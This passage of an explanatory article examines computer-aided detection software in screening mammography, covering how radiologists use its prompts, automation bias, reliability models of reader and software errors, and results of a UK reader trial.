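# Computer-aided detection in screening mammography and how radiologists use its prompts

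## How mammograms are read and what computer prompts add

Screening mammography uses X-rays to look for breast cancer in women without symptoms, so that tumours can be found while they are small and easier to treat. Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that searches the same images and marks areas for an expert to check. It reached American clinics after 1998, and deep-learning artificial intelligence (AI) has since succeeded it. In tests, the older software found most cancers on its own, but in a large British experiment it did not change the experts' average accuracy. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) used reliability engineering, psychology and sociology to analyse that experiment in *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography*. They concluded that the marks had improved some decisions and worsened others. Explaining this result requires knowing how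 experts read mammograms and how the software's makers expected them to use the marks.

### Reading a screening case

A screening case usually consists of four images, two views of each breast. The reader, who may be a radiologist, a specially trained radiographer or a breast clinician, compares the left breast with the right and the new images with any earlier ones. The reader looks for masses, distortions in the normal pattern of the tissue, and microcalcifications, which are tiny specks of calcium that sometimes cluster where a cancer is growing. The reader then decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. These tests include more imaging and sometimes a biopsy (the removal of a tissue sample), and most recalled women turn out not to have cancer.

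In an ordinary screening programme, fewer than one in a hundred women screened have cancer, though the rate depends on their age and the time since their last screen. A reader may therefore go through more than a hundred normal cases for every cancer. As an illustration, suppose that 1,000 women attend, 8 of them have cancer, and a single reader recalls 56.

| | Recalled | Not recalled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
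| Cancer | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| No cancer | 50 | 942 | 992 |
| Total | 56 | 944 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the reader recalls, here 6 out of 8, or 75%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader does not recall, here 942 out of 992, or about 95%. The recall rate is 5.6%, and roughly one recalled woman in nine has cancer. Some researchers measure how well a reader distinguishes cancers from normal cases by adding sensitivity and specificity and subtracting one, which gives 0.70 for this reader and zero for someone who recalls women at random.

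The two women whose cancers were missed receive a negative result. If one of them is diagnosed before her next screen is due, doctors call the cancer an interval cancer.

The small number of cancers also makes sensitivity hard to measure. Finding one more cancer would raise this reader's sensitivity by 12.5 percentage points, while one more false recall would lower specificity by only a tenth of a point. A study would need many thousands of women to include enough cancers for a stable estimate. Researchers therefore often use an enriched test set, which has a far higher proportion of cancers than real screening, but as Alberdi and colleagues pointed out, readers may behave differently when cancer is common.

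### Missed cancers, and one reader or two

Screening misses up to a quarter of cancers, according to Diagnostic Imaging Europe's *CAD comes under scrutiny in breast screening debate*, a 2010 review article. Cancers found at screening are smaller and have less obvious features than those that cause symptoms. When experts re-examine the earlier mammograms of women whose cancers screening missed, they can see between 27% and 70% of the tumours. Hindsight probably inflates these percentages, since a reviewer who knows the image contains a cancer will look harder and doubt less.

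A reader can miss a visible cancer by not noticing it, or by noticing it and judging it harmless. CAD's makers designed it to catch the unnoticed cancers. Hologic's *ImageChecker D v8.1–8.3 User Manual*, written for a later version of the best-known CAD product, attributes half of undetected cancers to "observational oversights" and compares the software to a spellchecker. Hologic sells the software, so its figure needs some caution. Even if the figure is right, CAD was not meant to catch the other half. A mark can bring a reader back to an area already dismissed, but it does not explain why the first judgment was wrong.

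The older way to reduce missed cancers is double reading, in which two readers judge each case separately and a third reader or a panel settles disagreements, a step called arbitration. Many European institutions do this, and Diagnostic Imaging Europe put the resulting reduction in the false-negative rate at 15%, at a high staffing cost. Double reading is common in the UK's national programme, and Alberdi and colleagues noted that the final decision often comes from a group discussion. In the United States, a single radiologist usually reads each case, and clinics there more often adopted CAD in place of a second reader.

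Whether software could serve as a second reader was disputed from the start. *R2 garners PMA approval from FDA for ImageChecker CAD workstation*, published in Diagnostic Imaging in July 1998, gave the list price of the first approved system as $179,500. It quoted Edward Sickles, then chief of breast imaging at the University of California, San Francisco, who thought the system "measurably better than nothing, but not as good as another radiologist". That might have made it worth buying for an American radiologist working alone. For a European programme that already had two readers, the question was whether CAD could replace one of them or add anything to both.

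### From film to prompt

Sickles was talking about the ImageChecker M1000, made by R2 Technology of Los Altos, California. Mammograms were on film at the time. As Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System* explained, a laser beam scanned the film and converted it into a digital signal, which a computer searched for suspicious areas. Markers, called prompts, appeared over those areas on a video display. The radiologist, who had already read the mammogram in the ordinary way, then looked again at those areas on the original film.

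R2 kept the details of its algorithm private, but a rival company described the main stages of its own software. In iCAD's *SecondLook Digital for Agfa CR Labeling and User Manual* (2009), the process runs as follows:

1. The software enhances the images so that specks of calcium and dense areas stand out.
2. One detector picks out possible microcalcifications and another picks out possible densities, a group that includes masses and distortions.
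3. The software groups specks into a cluster if there are at least three of them, no more than 4.1 millimetres apart. It traces the shape of each density by growing a region outward.
4. It computes features of each candidate, such as how much the specks in a cluster vary in size and shape, and a classifier selects the candidates that most resemble cancer.
5. It compares the remaining candidates across all four images and marks the most suspicious, up to a fixed maximum for the case.

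The software needs a threshold for deciding what to mark. With a lower threshold, it marks more cancers but also more normal tissue, and CAD designers have usually preferred extra marks to missed cancers. For the ImageChecker, Alberdi and colleagues cited a reported sensitivity of up to 90% and, from one study, an average of 2.06 prompts per case. These figures describe the software alone, so the sensitivity includes cancers that it prompted whether or not a reader acted on the prompt.

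At these rates, the software would place about 2,060 prompts in the illustrative group of 1,000 women and mark about 7 of the 8 cancers. Even if each of those 7 received a prompt in both views, only about 14 prompts, fewer than 1 in 100, would point to cancer. iCAD gave a similar proportion for its product, warning users that 99.6% of marks would fall on normal tissue or benign findings. The reader would already have found 6 of the 8 cancers without help. A prompt can help with either of the other 2 only if the software marks that cancer and the reader accepts the prompt. Estimates of CAD's potential benefit are meant to measure how often this happens, which cannot be inferred from a high overall sensitivity.

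The software also has weaknesses, some of which radiologists can learn. Hologic stated that its product detected calcifications better than masses and was less sensitive in dense breast tissue, which also makes mammograms harder for people to read. The product was not designed to detect skin thickening, nipple retraction or changes since an earlier mammogram.

A case can have several prompts, so researchers need a rule for deciding whether the software's output is correct. Alberdi and colleagues counted the output on a cancer case as correct if at least one prompt lay on the cancer, even if others lay elsewhere. A cancer is unmarked if the case has no prompts, and incorrectly marked if all the prompts lie away from the tumour. On a normal case, any prompt counts as an error. By this rule the software was wrong about a great many normal cases, and readers who used it for a while would almost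 certainly have noticed.

### What the makers asked of readers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the ImageChecker on 26 June 1998. The approval record, FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* (1998), describes a system meant to reduce oversights by drawing the radiologist's attention to regions of a screening mammogram "after the initial reading has been completed". The order of steps is therefore part of the approved use. The radiologist reads the case unaided and reaches a provisional decision, then displays the prompts, looks again at the marked places on the original mammogram, and makes a final decision.

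Hologic states in its manual for a later digital version of the product that the software is an aid to detection, not interpretation. The software leaves some lesions unmarked, and users "should not be dissuaded from working up a finding" (ordering further tests) because the device has failed to mark it. iCAD went further and told radiologists that neither the presence nor the absence of a mark should influence in any way their judgment of whether a finding was normal, benign or malignant, or what to do about it.

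Under these instructions, a prompt can change a decision only from no recall to recall. A reader who had decided against recall may look again at a marked area and change that decision, but a reader who had decided to recall must do so with or without a prompt. If every reader followed the instructions, CAD could never cause a reader to miss a cancer that he or she would otherwise have recalled, or spare a healthy woman a recall, so sensitivity could not fall and specificity could not rise. Consistent with this, iCAD's list of adverse effects includes a possible increase in false positives. If an experiment finds that prompts lower sensitivity or raise specificity, and chance can be ruled out, the readers were probably using the software in a way that the label does not allow.

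There are reasons to doubt that anyone could follow the rule exactly. In the same manual, iCAD also stated that radiologists base their decisions on the mammograms, the clinical information "and CAD marks", which is hard to reconcile with the instruction to let marks have no influence. More fundamentally, the absence of a prompt makes cancer less likely. If the software marks 90% of cancers and leaves a third of normal cases unmarked (the second figure is assumed for illustration), the unmarked cases among the 1,000 women would include about 330 normal cases and fewer than one of the 8 cancers. The chance of cancer in an unmarked case would be about 1 in 400, compared with 1 in 125 for the whole group.

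Alberdi and colleagues argued on these grounds that readers may find it psychologically impossible to ignore missing prompts altogether, and that requiring them to do so may be a mistaken rule of reasoning. This seems right for the average case, to which the calculation applies, but a faint shadow that makes a reader hesitate is not an average case. If the software tends to miss the same cancers that people find difficult, a missing prompt is least informative in those difficult cases, where the reader most wants to rely on it.

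### What deep-learning AI changes

The older CAD tools also used neural networks, but mostly to sort candidates by features that engineers had chosen. Deep-learning systems learn the useful features themselves from large collections of mammograms whose outcomes are known. The change in output is more noticeable to radiologists. MammoScreen 4, a current tool, marks findings as CAD did but also assigns a level of suspicion to each finding, each breast and the whole mammogram, according to a copy of its FDA summary hosted by Innolitics. It can also use earlier examinations in its analysis, which the older products could not.

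A score for the whole case changes what an unmarked image means. CAD users had to infer reassurance from the lack of prompts, whereas AI users may see a low score, which seems hard to treat purely as a cue for where to look. MammoScreen 4 is also a concurrent aid, so radiologists can see its output during the reading and no longer have to look at the images unaided first. The summary still includes a caution against basing decisions about a patient solely on the software's analysis.

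A screening programme can use a score in ways it could not use a set of marks. It can triage cases, sending low-scoring ones to one reader and high-scoring ones to two, or it can replace one of the two readers with the software and have people arbitrate when the software and the remaining reader disagree. Trials have tested both kinds of arrangement. In these trials, the software affects which cases get human attention and how much, in addition to any influence its marks have on the reader.

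### Automation bias

Psychologists had encountered over-reliance on computer aids in aviation before CAD went on sale. In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley described several ways that people's use of automation can go wrong. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues summarised Parasuraman and Riley's terms in *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter for medical imaging specialists. Disuse means neglecting useful warnings, and misuse means relying on the computer over one's own judgment even when the computer is wrong. Abuse means that designers or managers automate a task without regard to the effect on the people doing it. Disuse and misuse could both easily occur when radiologists read mammograms. A reader who has dismissed hundreds of false prompts may dismiss a true one, yet still feel reassured when a case has no prompts.

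The term automation bias comes from work by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues. In *Automation Bias*, they studied professional pilots in simulated flights and defined it as errors that arise when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Skitka's group then tested students. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half of them with a computer aid. The experimenters told the aided group that the aid was not completely reliable but the other instruments were. The aided group did better than the unaided group when the aid was right and worse when it was wrong, and many followed it against instruments they knew to be accurate.

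Mosier and Skitka separated two kinds of error, and both have a counterpart in mammography:

- An omission error is a failure to act because the aid gave no warning. A reader notices a slight distortion in dense tissue and would normally recall the woman. There is no prompt on it, she takes this as reassurance and lets the case go, and the distortion was a cancer.
- A commission error is a wrong action taken because the aid advised it. The software marks a place where normal tissue overlaps. The reader had seen nothing wrong there, but he recalls the woman because of the prompt, and further tests find nothing.

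Skitka's students had cockpit instruments that gave the right answer, so an error against them was plainly due to the aid's influence. A mammogram reader has only the image, which may be ambiguous, and may miss an unmarked cancer simply because it is very hard to see. In the handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues therefore defined automation bias as making more errors with the aid than without it on the same task. To show it in mammography, researchers need to know what readers would have decided about the same cases without prompts. Readers sometimes disagree with themselves when they see a case twice, so one changed decision proves little, and the evidence has to come from many readers and many cases.

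## A reliability model of a reader and a computer checking the same case

Engineers who design safety systems often give two components the same job, so that one can make up for the other's failures. In the early 2000s a British project, the Interdisciplinary Research Collaboration on Dependability (DIRC), applied this idea to CAD. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) treats the reader and the software as two parts of one system, whose output is the decision whether to recall a woman. Its equations cover only women who have cancer, so a failure always means a missed cancer.

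A second check can catch two kinds of miss. Some misses are random lapses, and repeating the same check would catch some of them. Others are systematic, because each reader and each algorithm tends to fail on particular kinds of case. Catching a systematic miss requires a second checker with different weaknesses from the first, a property engineers call diversity. An algorithm that was good at finding the cancers readers find hardest could therefore be very useful even if it did much worse on the rest.

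### Why separate checkers miss the same cases

The mathematics came from work on software for aircraft and nuclear plants. Companies sometimes commission two versions of a critical program from separate teams, hoping that the versions will not fail on the same inputs. If failures were independent, two programs that each failed once in a thousand demands would fail together once in a million.

The American computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in 1986 by running 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test cases. According to *Modeling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), the versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even so, when Knight and Leveson grouped the versions in threes and took the majority answer, the groups were on average about ten times as reliable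 as single versions.

In 1985 Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee proposed that separately written versions of a program tend to fail on the same inputs because some inputs are harder than others for everybody. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended their model to versions that teams write using deliberately different methods, and the extended model also applies to a reader and a CAD tool checking the same case.

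Let h(x) be the probability that an unaided reader misses the cancer in case x, and m(x) the probability that the software misses it. Suppose the two work separately. Then, for any one case, knowing whether the software missed the cancer gives no further information about whether the reader will, and the chance that both miss it is h(x) times m(x). For a cancer drawn at random, the chance is the average of that product over all cases. Writing E for an average over cases:

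P(both miss) = E(hm)

The covariance of h and m measures whether they rise and fall together from case to case. It is the average product of their distances from their own means:

Cov(h, m) = E[(h − E(h)) × (m − E(m))] = E(hm) − E(h)E(m)

Rearranging gives the main result:

P(both miss) = E(h)E(m) + Cov(h, m)

The first term is the probability that both miss a cancer if their misses are independent, and the covariance corrects for shared difficulty. Suppose half of all cancers are easy to detect and half are hard, and the reader and the software each miss 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Each misses 30% overall, so independence predicts that both will miss 9%. If their misses are independent only within each group, both miss 1% of the easy cancers and 25% of the hard ones, an average of 13%. If the software instead missed 50% of the cancers that are easy for the reader and 10%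 of those that are hard, both would miss only 5%.

The covariance can therefore be negative for a reader and a machine. For two readers drawn at random from the same pool, m is the same function as h, so the covariance is the variance of h, which is never negative. Software may have an advantage over a second human reader, provided that the cases difficult for it differ from those difficult for human readers.

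### How far the errors overlapped

The HTA trial, run by Paul Taylor and colleagues for the UK's Health Technology Assessment programme, supplied the data to check this. Its 50 readers judged the same 180 cases with and without prompts, so the share of unaided readers who missed a cancer estimates h for that case. Difficulty varied widely between cancers. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reported that 18 of the 60 cancers were recalled by all 50 unaided readers, while the average cancer was missed by about a quarter of the readers.

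Unaided readers made 2,994 decisions about cancers and got 741 of them wrong, or 24.7%. The software left 15 of the 60 cancers, or 25%, unmarked or incorrectly marked. If these failures were independent, reader and software would both have failed in about 6.2% of decisions. Alberdi and colleagues found that 427 of the 741 wrong decisions concerned cancers that the software had also missed, which is 14.3% of all 2,994 decisions. The covariance is the difference between these two percentages, about 8.1 percentage points, which is larger than the 6.2% expected under independence.

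The overlap also appears in the error rates of readers working without CAD, who could not have been copying the software's mistakes. They missed 14.0% of the cancers that the software marked correctly and 57.1% of those it got wrong. The link was weaker for normal cases. Readers wrongly recalled 15.5% of those the software left unmarked and 18.9% of those it marked.

If readers had used the prompts perfectly, they would have corrected the other 314 errors and raised their sensitivity by 10.5 points. The gain could have been about 18.5 points if the readers' errors had been independent of the computer's. More than two-fifths of that possible benefit was lost because the cases that were difficult for readers also tended to be difficult for the computer.

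These figures are less certain than they would be if the 2,994 decisions were independent. Alberdi and colleagues gave a 95% confidence interval of 13.0% to 15.6% for the misses that would remain, which is about what 2,994 independent decisions would produce. But the decisions concerned only 60 cancers, of which the software missed only 15, and another sample of 60 could give a noticeably different overlap.

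### Estimates of potential benefit

The best-known estimate of what prompts could achieve was more favourable. For *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography*, Warren Burhenne and colleagues (2000) collected 427 earlier mammograms of women whose cancers were later found by screening. The cancer was visible in retrospect in 286 of them. Panels of radiologists reviewed these blind and judged that 115 had warranted recall. The software correctly marked 89 of the 115, and the researchers concluded that prompting could have reduced the false-negative rate, which they put at 21%, by 77%, a gain in sensitivity of about 16 percentage points. Alberdi and colleagues noted in their handbook chapter that evaluations based on this work supported the FDA's approval of CAD.

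The equivalent figure from the HTA trial is 42%, since the software correctly marked the cancer in 314 of the 741 errors. Part of the gap probably comes from how Warren Burhenne's group defined a missed cancer. Reporting on the same mammograms, Birdwell, Ikeda and colleagues (2001) stated that a majority of the reviewing radiologists had recommended recall in 112 of the 286 visible cases. A rule of this kind keeps only the cancers that most radiologists would recall on a second look. If the software also does badly on the cancers it excludes, its score on the rest will overstate its value. The HTA set may have the opposite bias, because Taylor's group deliberately included 20 interval cancers that screening had missed.

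The 21% is also hard to interpret. Warren Burhenne and colleagues divided 115 by the sum of 427 and 115, which counts each of the 115 women twice, as a miss at her earlier screen and as a success at her later one. The calculation also leaves out cancers found between screens.

Both estimates assume two things about readers:

- They recall every cancer that the software marks correctly.
- They still recall every cancer they would have recalled alone, even when the software fails to mark it.

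Neither assumption held in the HTA trial, where readers using CAD missed 12.4% of the cancers it correctly marked and also missed some that they had recalled without it. Health Imaging's *AJR: Mammo CAD boosts sensitivity + recall rate*, a news report on a later reader study by Robert Nishikawa's group, described how the first assumption can fail. The group warned that if radiologists recognise only a third of the software's correct detections, they may have to read several thousand mammograms before they find CAD useful.

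Warren Burhenne's group added that the benefit would come without more recalls, because 14 radiologists had recalled 8.3% of women before their clinics installed CAD and 7.6% afterwards. This is reassuring about false alarms, but the rate would also stay flat if radiologists ignored most prompts, and they would then benefit little from the correct ones.

Other retrospective studies produced similar percentages. AuntMinnie's *CAD may cut down on missed breast cancers* reported that a rival product had marked 72% of 174 missed cancers. In this study, a cancer counted as missed if at least one reviewing radiologist had picked it out on the earlier images. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *Computers Significantly Increase Breast Cancer Detection Rate* (2004) gave a figure of 71%. Its headline presents the increase as fact, but the text describes a "potential" that researchers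 had estimated by running the software on old mammograms.

The estimate also depends on how many marks a screening programme will accept. A Dutch team wanted software to flag possible misses after double reading, with little extra work for readers. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Standalone mammo CAD uncovers screening misses*, the software could have found just over 10% of the cancers that both readers had missed.

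### When the software's output changes the reader's decision

The model so far treats the reader and the software as separate, which is justified only if prompts do nothing except point to overlooked features. In Strigini and colleagues' model of that intended procedure, the system misses a cancer if neither the reader nor the software detects the relevant feature, or if either detects it but the reader judges it harmless.

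Researchers concluded that the model was unsuitable. Noticing a feature and judging it may not be separate steps in a reader's mind, so they have no clear way to measure the error rate of each. A reader may also judge a feature differently because the software marked it.

Their alternative makes no assumption about how readers use the output. Let r(x) be the probability that the reader misses cancer x when the software's output is right, and w(x) the probability when it is wrong. The difference, t(x) = w(x) − r(x), measures how closely the reader's success follows the software's. Averaging over all cancers gives:

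P(reader misses) = E(r) + E(m)E(t) + Cov(m, t)

The estimates of potential benefit are a special case in which r is zero, so readers never miss a correctly marked cancer, and w equals h, so wrong output does no harm. The formula then reduces to E(hm), the joint misses of the earlier model. Automation bias would make w larger than h for some cases.

Strigini and colleagues illustrated the model with invented but realistic numbers. They assumed that 90% of cancers in practice are easy and 10% are difficult, and that the software misses 7% of the easy ones and 41% of the difficult ones. The reader misses 14% of easy cancers when the software's output is right and 18% when it is wrong. For difficult cancers, the reader misses 40% and 90%. They then compared two improvements to the software, each cutting its misses tenfold in one class. The table adds the software's average miss rate and the result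 for flawless software, both calculated from the same numbers.

| Software | Software misses | Reader with software misses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Improved on easy cancers | 4.7% | 18.7% |
| Improved on difficult cancers | 6.7% | 17.1% |
| Flawless | 0% | 16.6% |

The tool that improved on easy cancers scores better when tested alone, but it barely helps the reader, who finds most of those cancers anyway. Even with flawless software, the reader misses 16.6% of cancers because they still reject some correct prompts. Only a change in how the reader responds to prompts could lower that percentage.

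Researchers can use the same formula to apply trial results to practice. If difficult cancers made up 20% of a test set instead of 10%, the original system would miss 23.5% of cancers, and researchers could correct for the difference by reweighting the two classes. This works only if readers behave the same way in both settings, but Strigini and colleagues warned that readers may become complacent as they get used to the tool.

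The value of t partly reflects cancers that are hard for both the reader and the software, so it doesn't measure only the software's effect on the reader. With prompts, readers in the HTA trial missed 59.4% of the cancers that the software got wrong and 12.4% of those it got right, a gap of 47 points. The gap was already 43 points when the same readers saw no prompts, so most of it reflects cancers that are hard for both.

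### Tuning software to differ from its readers

If the overlap in errors limits CAD, designers could try to reduce it instead of raising the software's overall accuracy. In a 2005 paper, Alberdi and colleagues proposed making the software more sensitive to the classes of cancer that readers tend to miss, even if its average sensitivity and specificity did not improve. They suggested that designers might tune it separately for each reader.

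In the HTA figures, the software missed 25% of all cancers but was wrong in 58% of the cases where an unaided reader missed a cancer. A tool whose errors were unrelated to the readers' could therefore miss 58% of all cancers and still offer the same potential benefit as the software. The idea also has support from outside mammography. The handbook chapter cites 1985 work by Robert Sorkin and David Woods, who concluded that optimising a computer monitor as though it worked alone does not always give the best joint performance with a human operator.

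However, a program that differs from the reader can still be too inaccurate to help. Littlewood and colleagues pointed out that two weaker but more diverse programs can beat a pair of better ones, and also that a very different program can be so unreliable that the pair does worse. The 58% calculation assumes that wrong output never harms the reader's performance, and this assumption matters more as wrong output becomes more common. Making the program more sensitive to difficult cancers would probably also produce more false prompts, and Strigini and colleagues noted that too many of these could make the tool useless.

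Alberdi and colleagues suggested exploring the idea but did not test it. They expected any gain to depend on the algorithm and how much it could be tuned. Dense tissue, which is difficult for both readers and software, may also limit the gain.

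## Fifty UK readers with and without prompts

Paul Taylor's group ran the HTA trial to find out whether CAD would be useful in the UK's national breast screening programme. Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005) reported in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity of screening* that prompts made no significant difference to readers' average sensitivity or specificity. The DIRC researchers then obtained the raw data and examined which decisions had changed, for which readers and on which cases. They found evidence that prompts influenced readers in both directions, though some of it is much stronger than the rest.

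### The trial and its average result

Thirty radiologists, 15 radiographers and 5 breast clinicians took part at five screening centres between January 2001 and July 2002. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues described them in *CAD in mammography* (2008) as experienced readers who each interpreted at least 5,000 mammograms a year but had not used CAD before.

The test set contained 120 normal cases and 60 cancers, 40 of which screening had detected. The other 20 were interval cancers, for which the readers saw the earlier mammograms on which screening had missed the disease. Taylor's group deliberately mixed easy and difficult cancers with different signs, so the set does not reproduce the mix of cancers that a screening programme would encounter. One in three cases was a cancer, a far higher proportion than in screening.

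Each reader judged every case twice, once with prompts and once without, at least a week apart. The order was random for each reader, which kept practice from favouring either condition. Readers always had the original films and a paper printout of the digitised images, which showed the prompts in one condition only. After training in CAD, they decided whether to recall each woman, working as though no second reader would see the case. They also marked suspicious areas on a diagram of the mammograms and rated how suspicious each one was. Because the same people judged the same cases in both conditions, differences in skill or case difficulty could not produce a difference between the averages.

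Prompts barely changed the readers' average performance. The DIRC group reported that readers recalled 75.3% of cancers without prompts and 75.8% with them, with specificity of 81.7% and 81.8% respectively. Taylor and colleagues reported a slightly higher 95% confidence interval for sensitivity, 76% to 80% in both conditions, but also found little change. Radiologists and radiographers did not differ significantly from each other.

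Taylor's group then ran a second experiment with cases that favoured the software. Thirty-five readers judged 120 cases, including 44 cancers that a reader had previously missed, and the researchers preferentially chose cancers that the software marked. With prompts, sensitivity rose from 78% to 81%, but the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from a loss of 0.3 percentage points to a gain of 6.4. Specificity rose from 86% to 87%, which could also be due to chance. An economic analysis of the two experiments found that prompting would increase costs, and Taylor and colleagues concluded that they had not made the case for using CAD in the national programme.

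They suggested that the software marked too much normal tissue and too few subtle cancers, and that prompts could not help readers decide what a visible feature meant. They added that readers might use prompts better with more experience. A simpler possibility is that readers learned to ignore the prompts, most of which were false. If so, their decisions should not have depended on whether the software was right. The DIRC group tested this by pairing each reader's two decisions on the same case.

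### Decisions that changed

A reader's decision on a case could be better, worse or the same with prompts. The change in average accuracy equals the share of decisions that got better minus the share that got worse. An average change of zero can mean that no decisions changed or that the improvements and new errors balanced. Alberdi and colleagues had 2,988 complete pairs of decisions, with and without prompts, for cancers and 5,986 for normal cases. The table shows how many changed.

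| Type of case | Worse with prompts | Better with prompts | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 113 | 147 | +34 |
| Cancer, unmarked or incorrectly marked | 89 | 73 | −16 |
| Normal, no prompts | 42 | 103 | +61 |
| Normal, one or more prompts | 495 | 443 | −52 |

Readers changed 422 decisions on cancers, or 14%, for a net gain of 18 correct decisions. They changed 1,083 decisions on normal cases, or 18%, for a net gain of 9. Many of these changes were probably ordinary inconsistency between two readings of the same case. But inconsistency alone should produce about as many improvements as new errors, however difficult the case and whether the software was right or wrong.

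In the trial, whether readers' changed decisions tended to be better or worse depended on whether the software was correct. For cancers the software failed to mark correctly, the odds that a changed decision was worse were 89 to 73, or 1.22. For correctly marked cancers, they were 113 to 147, or 0.77. The ratio of these odds is 1.58 (p = 0.027), so a difference at least this large would arise about 3 times in 100 if the software's correctness had no influence. For normal cases, the ratio was 2.74, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about once in ten million trials.

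These tests treat every changed decision as separate evidence, even though many of the decisions concern the same few cancers. Alberdi and colleagues also ran a safer analysis with one value for each case, the change in the share of readers who judged it wrongly. This gave p = 0.045 for cancers, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05, and p = 0.003 for normal cases, well below it.

The paired decisions also give somewhat stronger evidence that correct prompts helped than that the software's errors did harm. A split at least as uneven as 89 to 73 would occur almost a quarter of the time in 162 coin tosses, but one at least as uneven as 147 to 113 would occur only about 4% of the time in 260 tosses. The benefit of correct prompts was still small. The net gain of 34 was about a ninth of the 314 errors that perfect use of the prompts would have corrected.

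The trial's clearest effect was a drop in false recalls on normal cases without prompts. The software placed no prompts on 21 of the 120 normal cases, and the false recall rate on these fell from 15.5% without CAD to 9.7% with it. On the 99 normal cases with prompts, the rate rose from 18.9% to 20.0%, which could be due to chance. The rise was much smaller per decision than the drop, but it applied to nearly five times as many cases, so average specificity hardly changed.

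If prompts had only made readers look again at marked areas, they could not have reduced false recalls. Most likely, the absence of prompts reassured readers who were in doubt. These readers may not have broken the makers' rule against cancelling a recall because a prompt is missing. In their handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues suggested that readers who expect prompts may delay a recall they would otherwise have made until they see what the software marks. Their final decision then depends on the prompts, even though they never reversed a decision to recall.

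### Readers who gained and readers who lost

The paired counts do not separate readers by skill. Alberdi and colleagues reported in 2005 that CAD tended to make the easier cancers even easier to detect, and those that more than 60% of unaided readers missed even harder. Povyakalo and colleagues extended this analysis in 2013 to test whether the effect also varied with the reader's skill.

The researchers measured each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without CAD. They measured each reader's discriminating ability as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, also without CAD. The readers' scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.76, with an average of 0.57. The researchers then fitted two equations to estimate the probability that a reader with a given score will recall a cancer of a given difficulty, one without prompts and one with them. Subtracting the probability without prompts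 from the probability with prompts gives the estimated impact of CAD for that combination of reader and cancer.

The researchers used a stepwise procedure to choose the terms in the equations. It started with a constant and added or removed terms, including squares, cubes and products of difficulty and ability. It kept a term only if the term improved the fit enough to outweigh a penalty for complexity. Both final equations contained products of difficulty and ability, so the estimated effect of a cancer's difficulty depended on the reader's ability.

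The group drew a contour map of the prompts' estimated impact by cancer difficulty and reader ability. It showed gains for readers of middling ability on fairly easy cancers and losses for the best readers on harder ones. Prompts raised the estimated chance of recall from 66% to 75% at the point of greatest gain and lowered it from 74% to 51% at the point of greatest loss.

Povyakalo's group checked the map against the actual decisions by dividing the readers at a score of 0.65 and the cancers at a difficulty of 0.5. With CAD, the 44 less discriminating readers' sensitivity for the 45 easier cancers was 1.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). The 6 most discriminating readers' sensitivity for the 15 difficult cancers was 14.5 points lower with CAD (3.4 to 25.7).

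The 14.5-point loss involves far fewer decisions than the 1.6-point gain. Without CAD, the six readers got 36 of their 89 recorded decisions on the difficult cancers right, so the loss means about 13 fewer correct recalls. The gain for the larger group means about 32 more.

The loss is also less certain than its confidence interval suggests. The researchers chose the score of 0.65, which they called an "ad hoc" separator, because the map showed losses above it and gains below. They then tested the resulting groups on the same data, and the interval does not account for this. The largest estimated loss is at the very top of the ability range, where there was only one reader.

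Part of the loss may be regression to the mean. People who score well in one session are often skilled and lucky, and the luck tends not to last. Povyakalo's group identified the best readers from their session without CAD, then used the same session as the baseline for measuring CAD's effect. These readers would probably have done somewhat worse in the other session even if the prompts had no influence.

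Povyakalo and colleagues replied to this objection that regression to the mean was unlikely to have had much influence, because the readers' discriminating ability had no statistically significant correlation with their sensitivity without CAD (p = 0.08). This reply is weak because a reader's sensitivity is part of the discriminating ability score by definition, so good luck in recalling cancers raises both. A p-value of 0.08 is also poor evidence that two quantities are unrelated.

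A better safeguard is to average each reader's score over both sessions, so that luck in either one counts equally. Alberdi and colleagues did this in the 2008 study and still found a statistically significant loss among the best 10% to 20% of readers. This result makes it less plausible that regression to the mean explains the whole loss, although it is not a replication because it comes from the same trial.

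With CAD, easy cancers tended overall to become easier and hard ones harder. Regression to the mean would produce the opposite pattern, because cancers that seem hard in one session should on average seem easier in the next, and easy ones harder. For example, results for the 18 cancers that every unaided reader recalled could only stay the same or get worse, and readers made four errors on them with CAD. This bias may therefore have hidden part of the effect.

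It is unclear why the best readers did worse with prompts. If the software's mistakes had misled them, their performance should have fallen most on the cancers it marked incorrectly. There is some support for this, since their sensitivity for interval cancers fell by about 12 points and the software correctly marked only 9 of those 20 cancers. But when Povyakalo and colleagues analysed correctly and incorrectly marked cancers separately, they found no significant effect in either group. In their equations, the greatest loss was also on correctly marked cancers, where the top reader's estimated chance of recall fell from 71% to 28%. An estimate for one reader at the edge of the data deserves little weight, but over-reliance on missing prompts cannot explain a loss on cancers that the software marked correctly.

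Taylor's team, the original investigators, found no evidence that CAD affected able and less able readers differently, as Povyakalo's group acknowledged. Both findings could be right if Taylor's team compared the readers over all 60 cancers, because the 45 easier ones would dilute a loss on the other 15. There were also so few readers at the top of the range that a real difference could go undetected. The claim that CAD harms the best readers should be tested in a new trial, with the groups defined in advance, before anyone uses it to decide who should work with CAD.

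### What the readers marked

The analyses so far count a recall as correct if the woman has cancer, even if the reader was worried about the wrong part of the breast. If the software misses a cancer but marks harmless tissue nearby, and the reader recalls the woman because of that false prompt, the recall would count in the trial's results as a cancer detected with the help of CAD.

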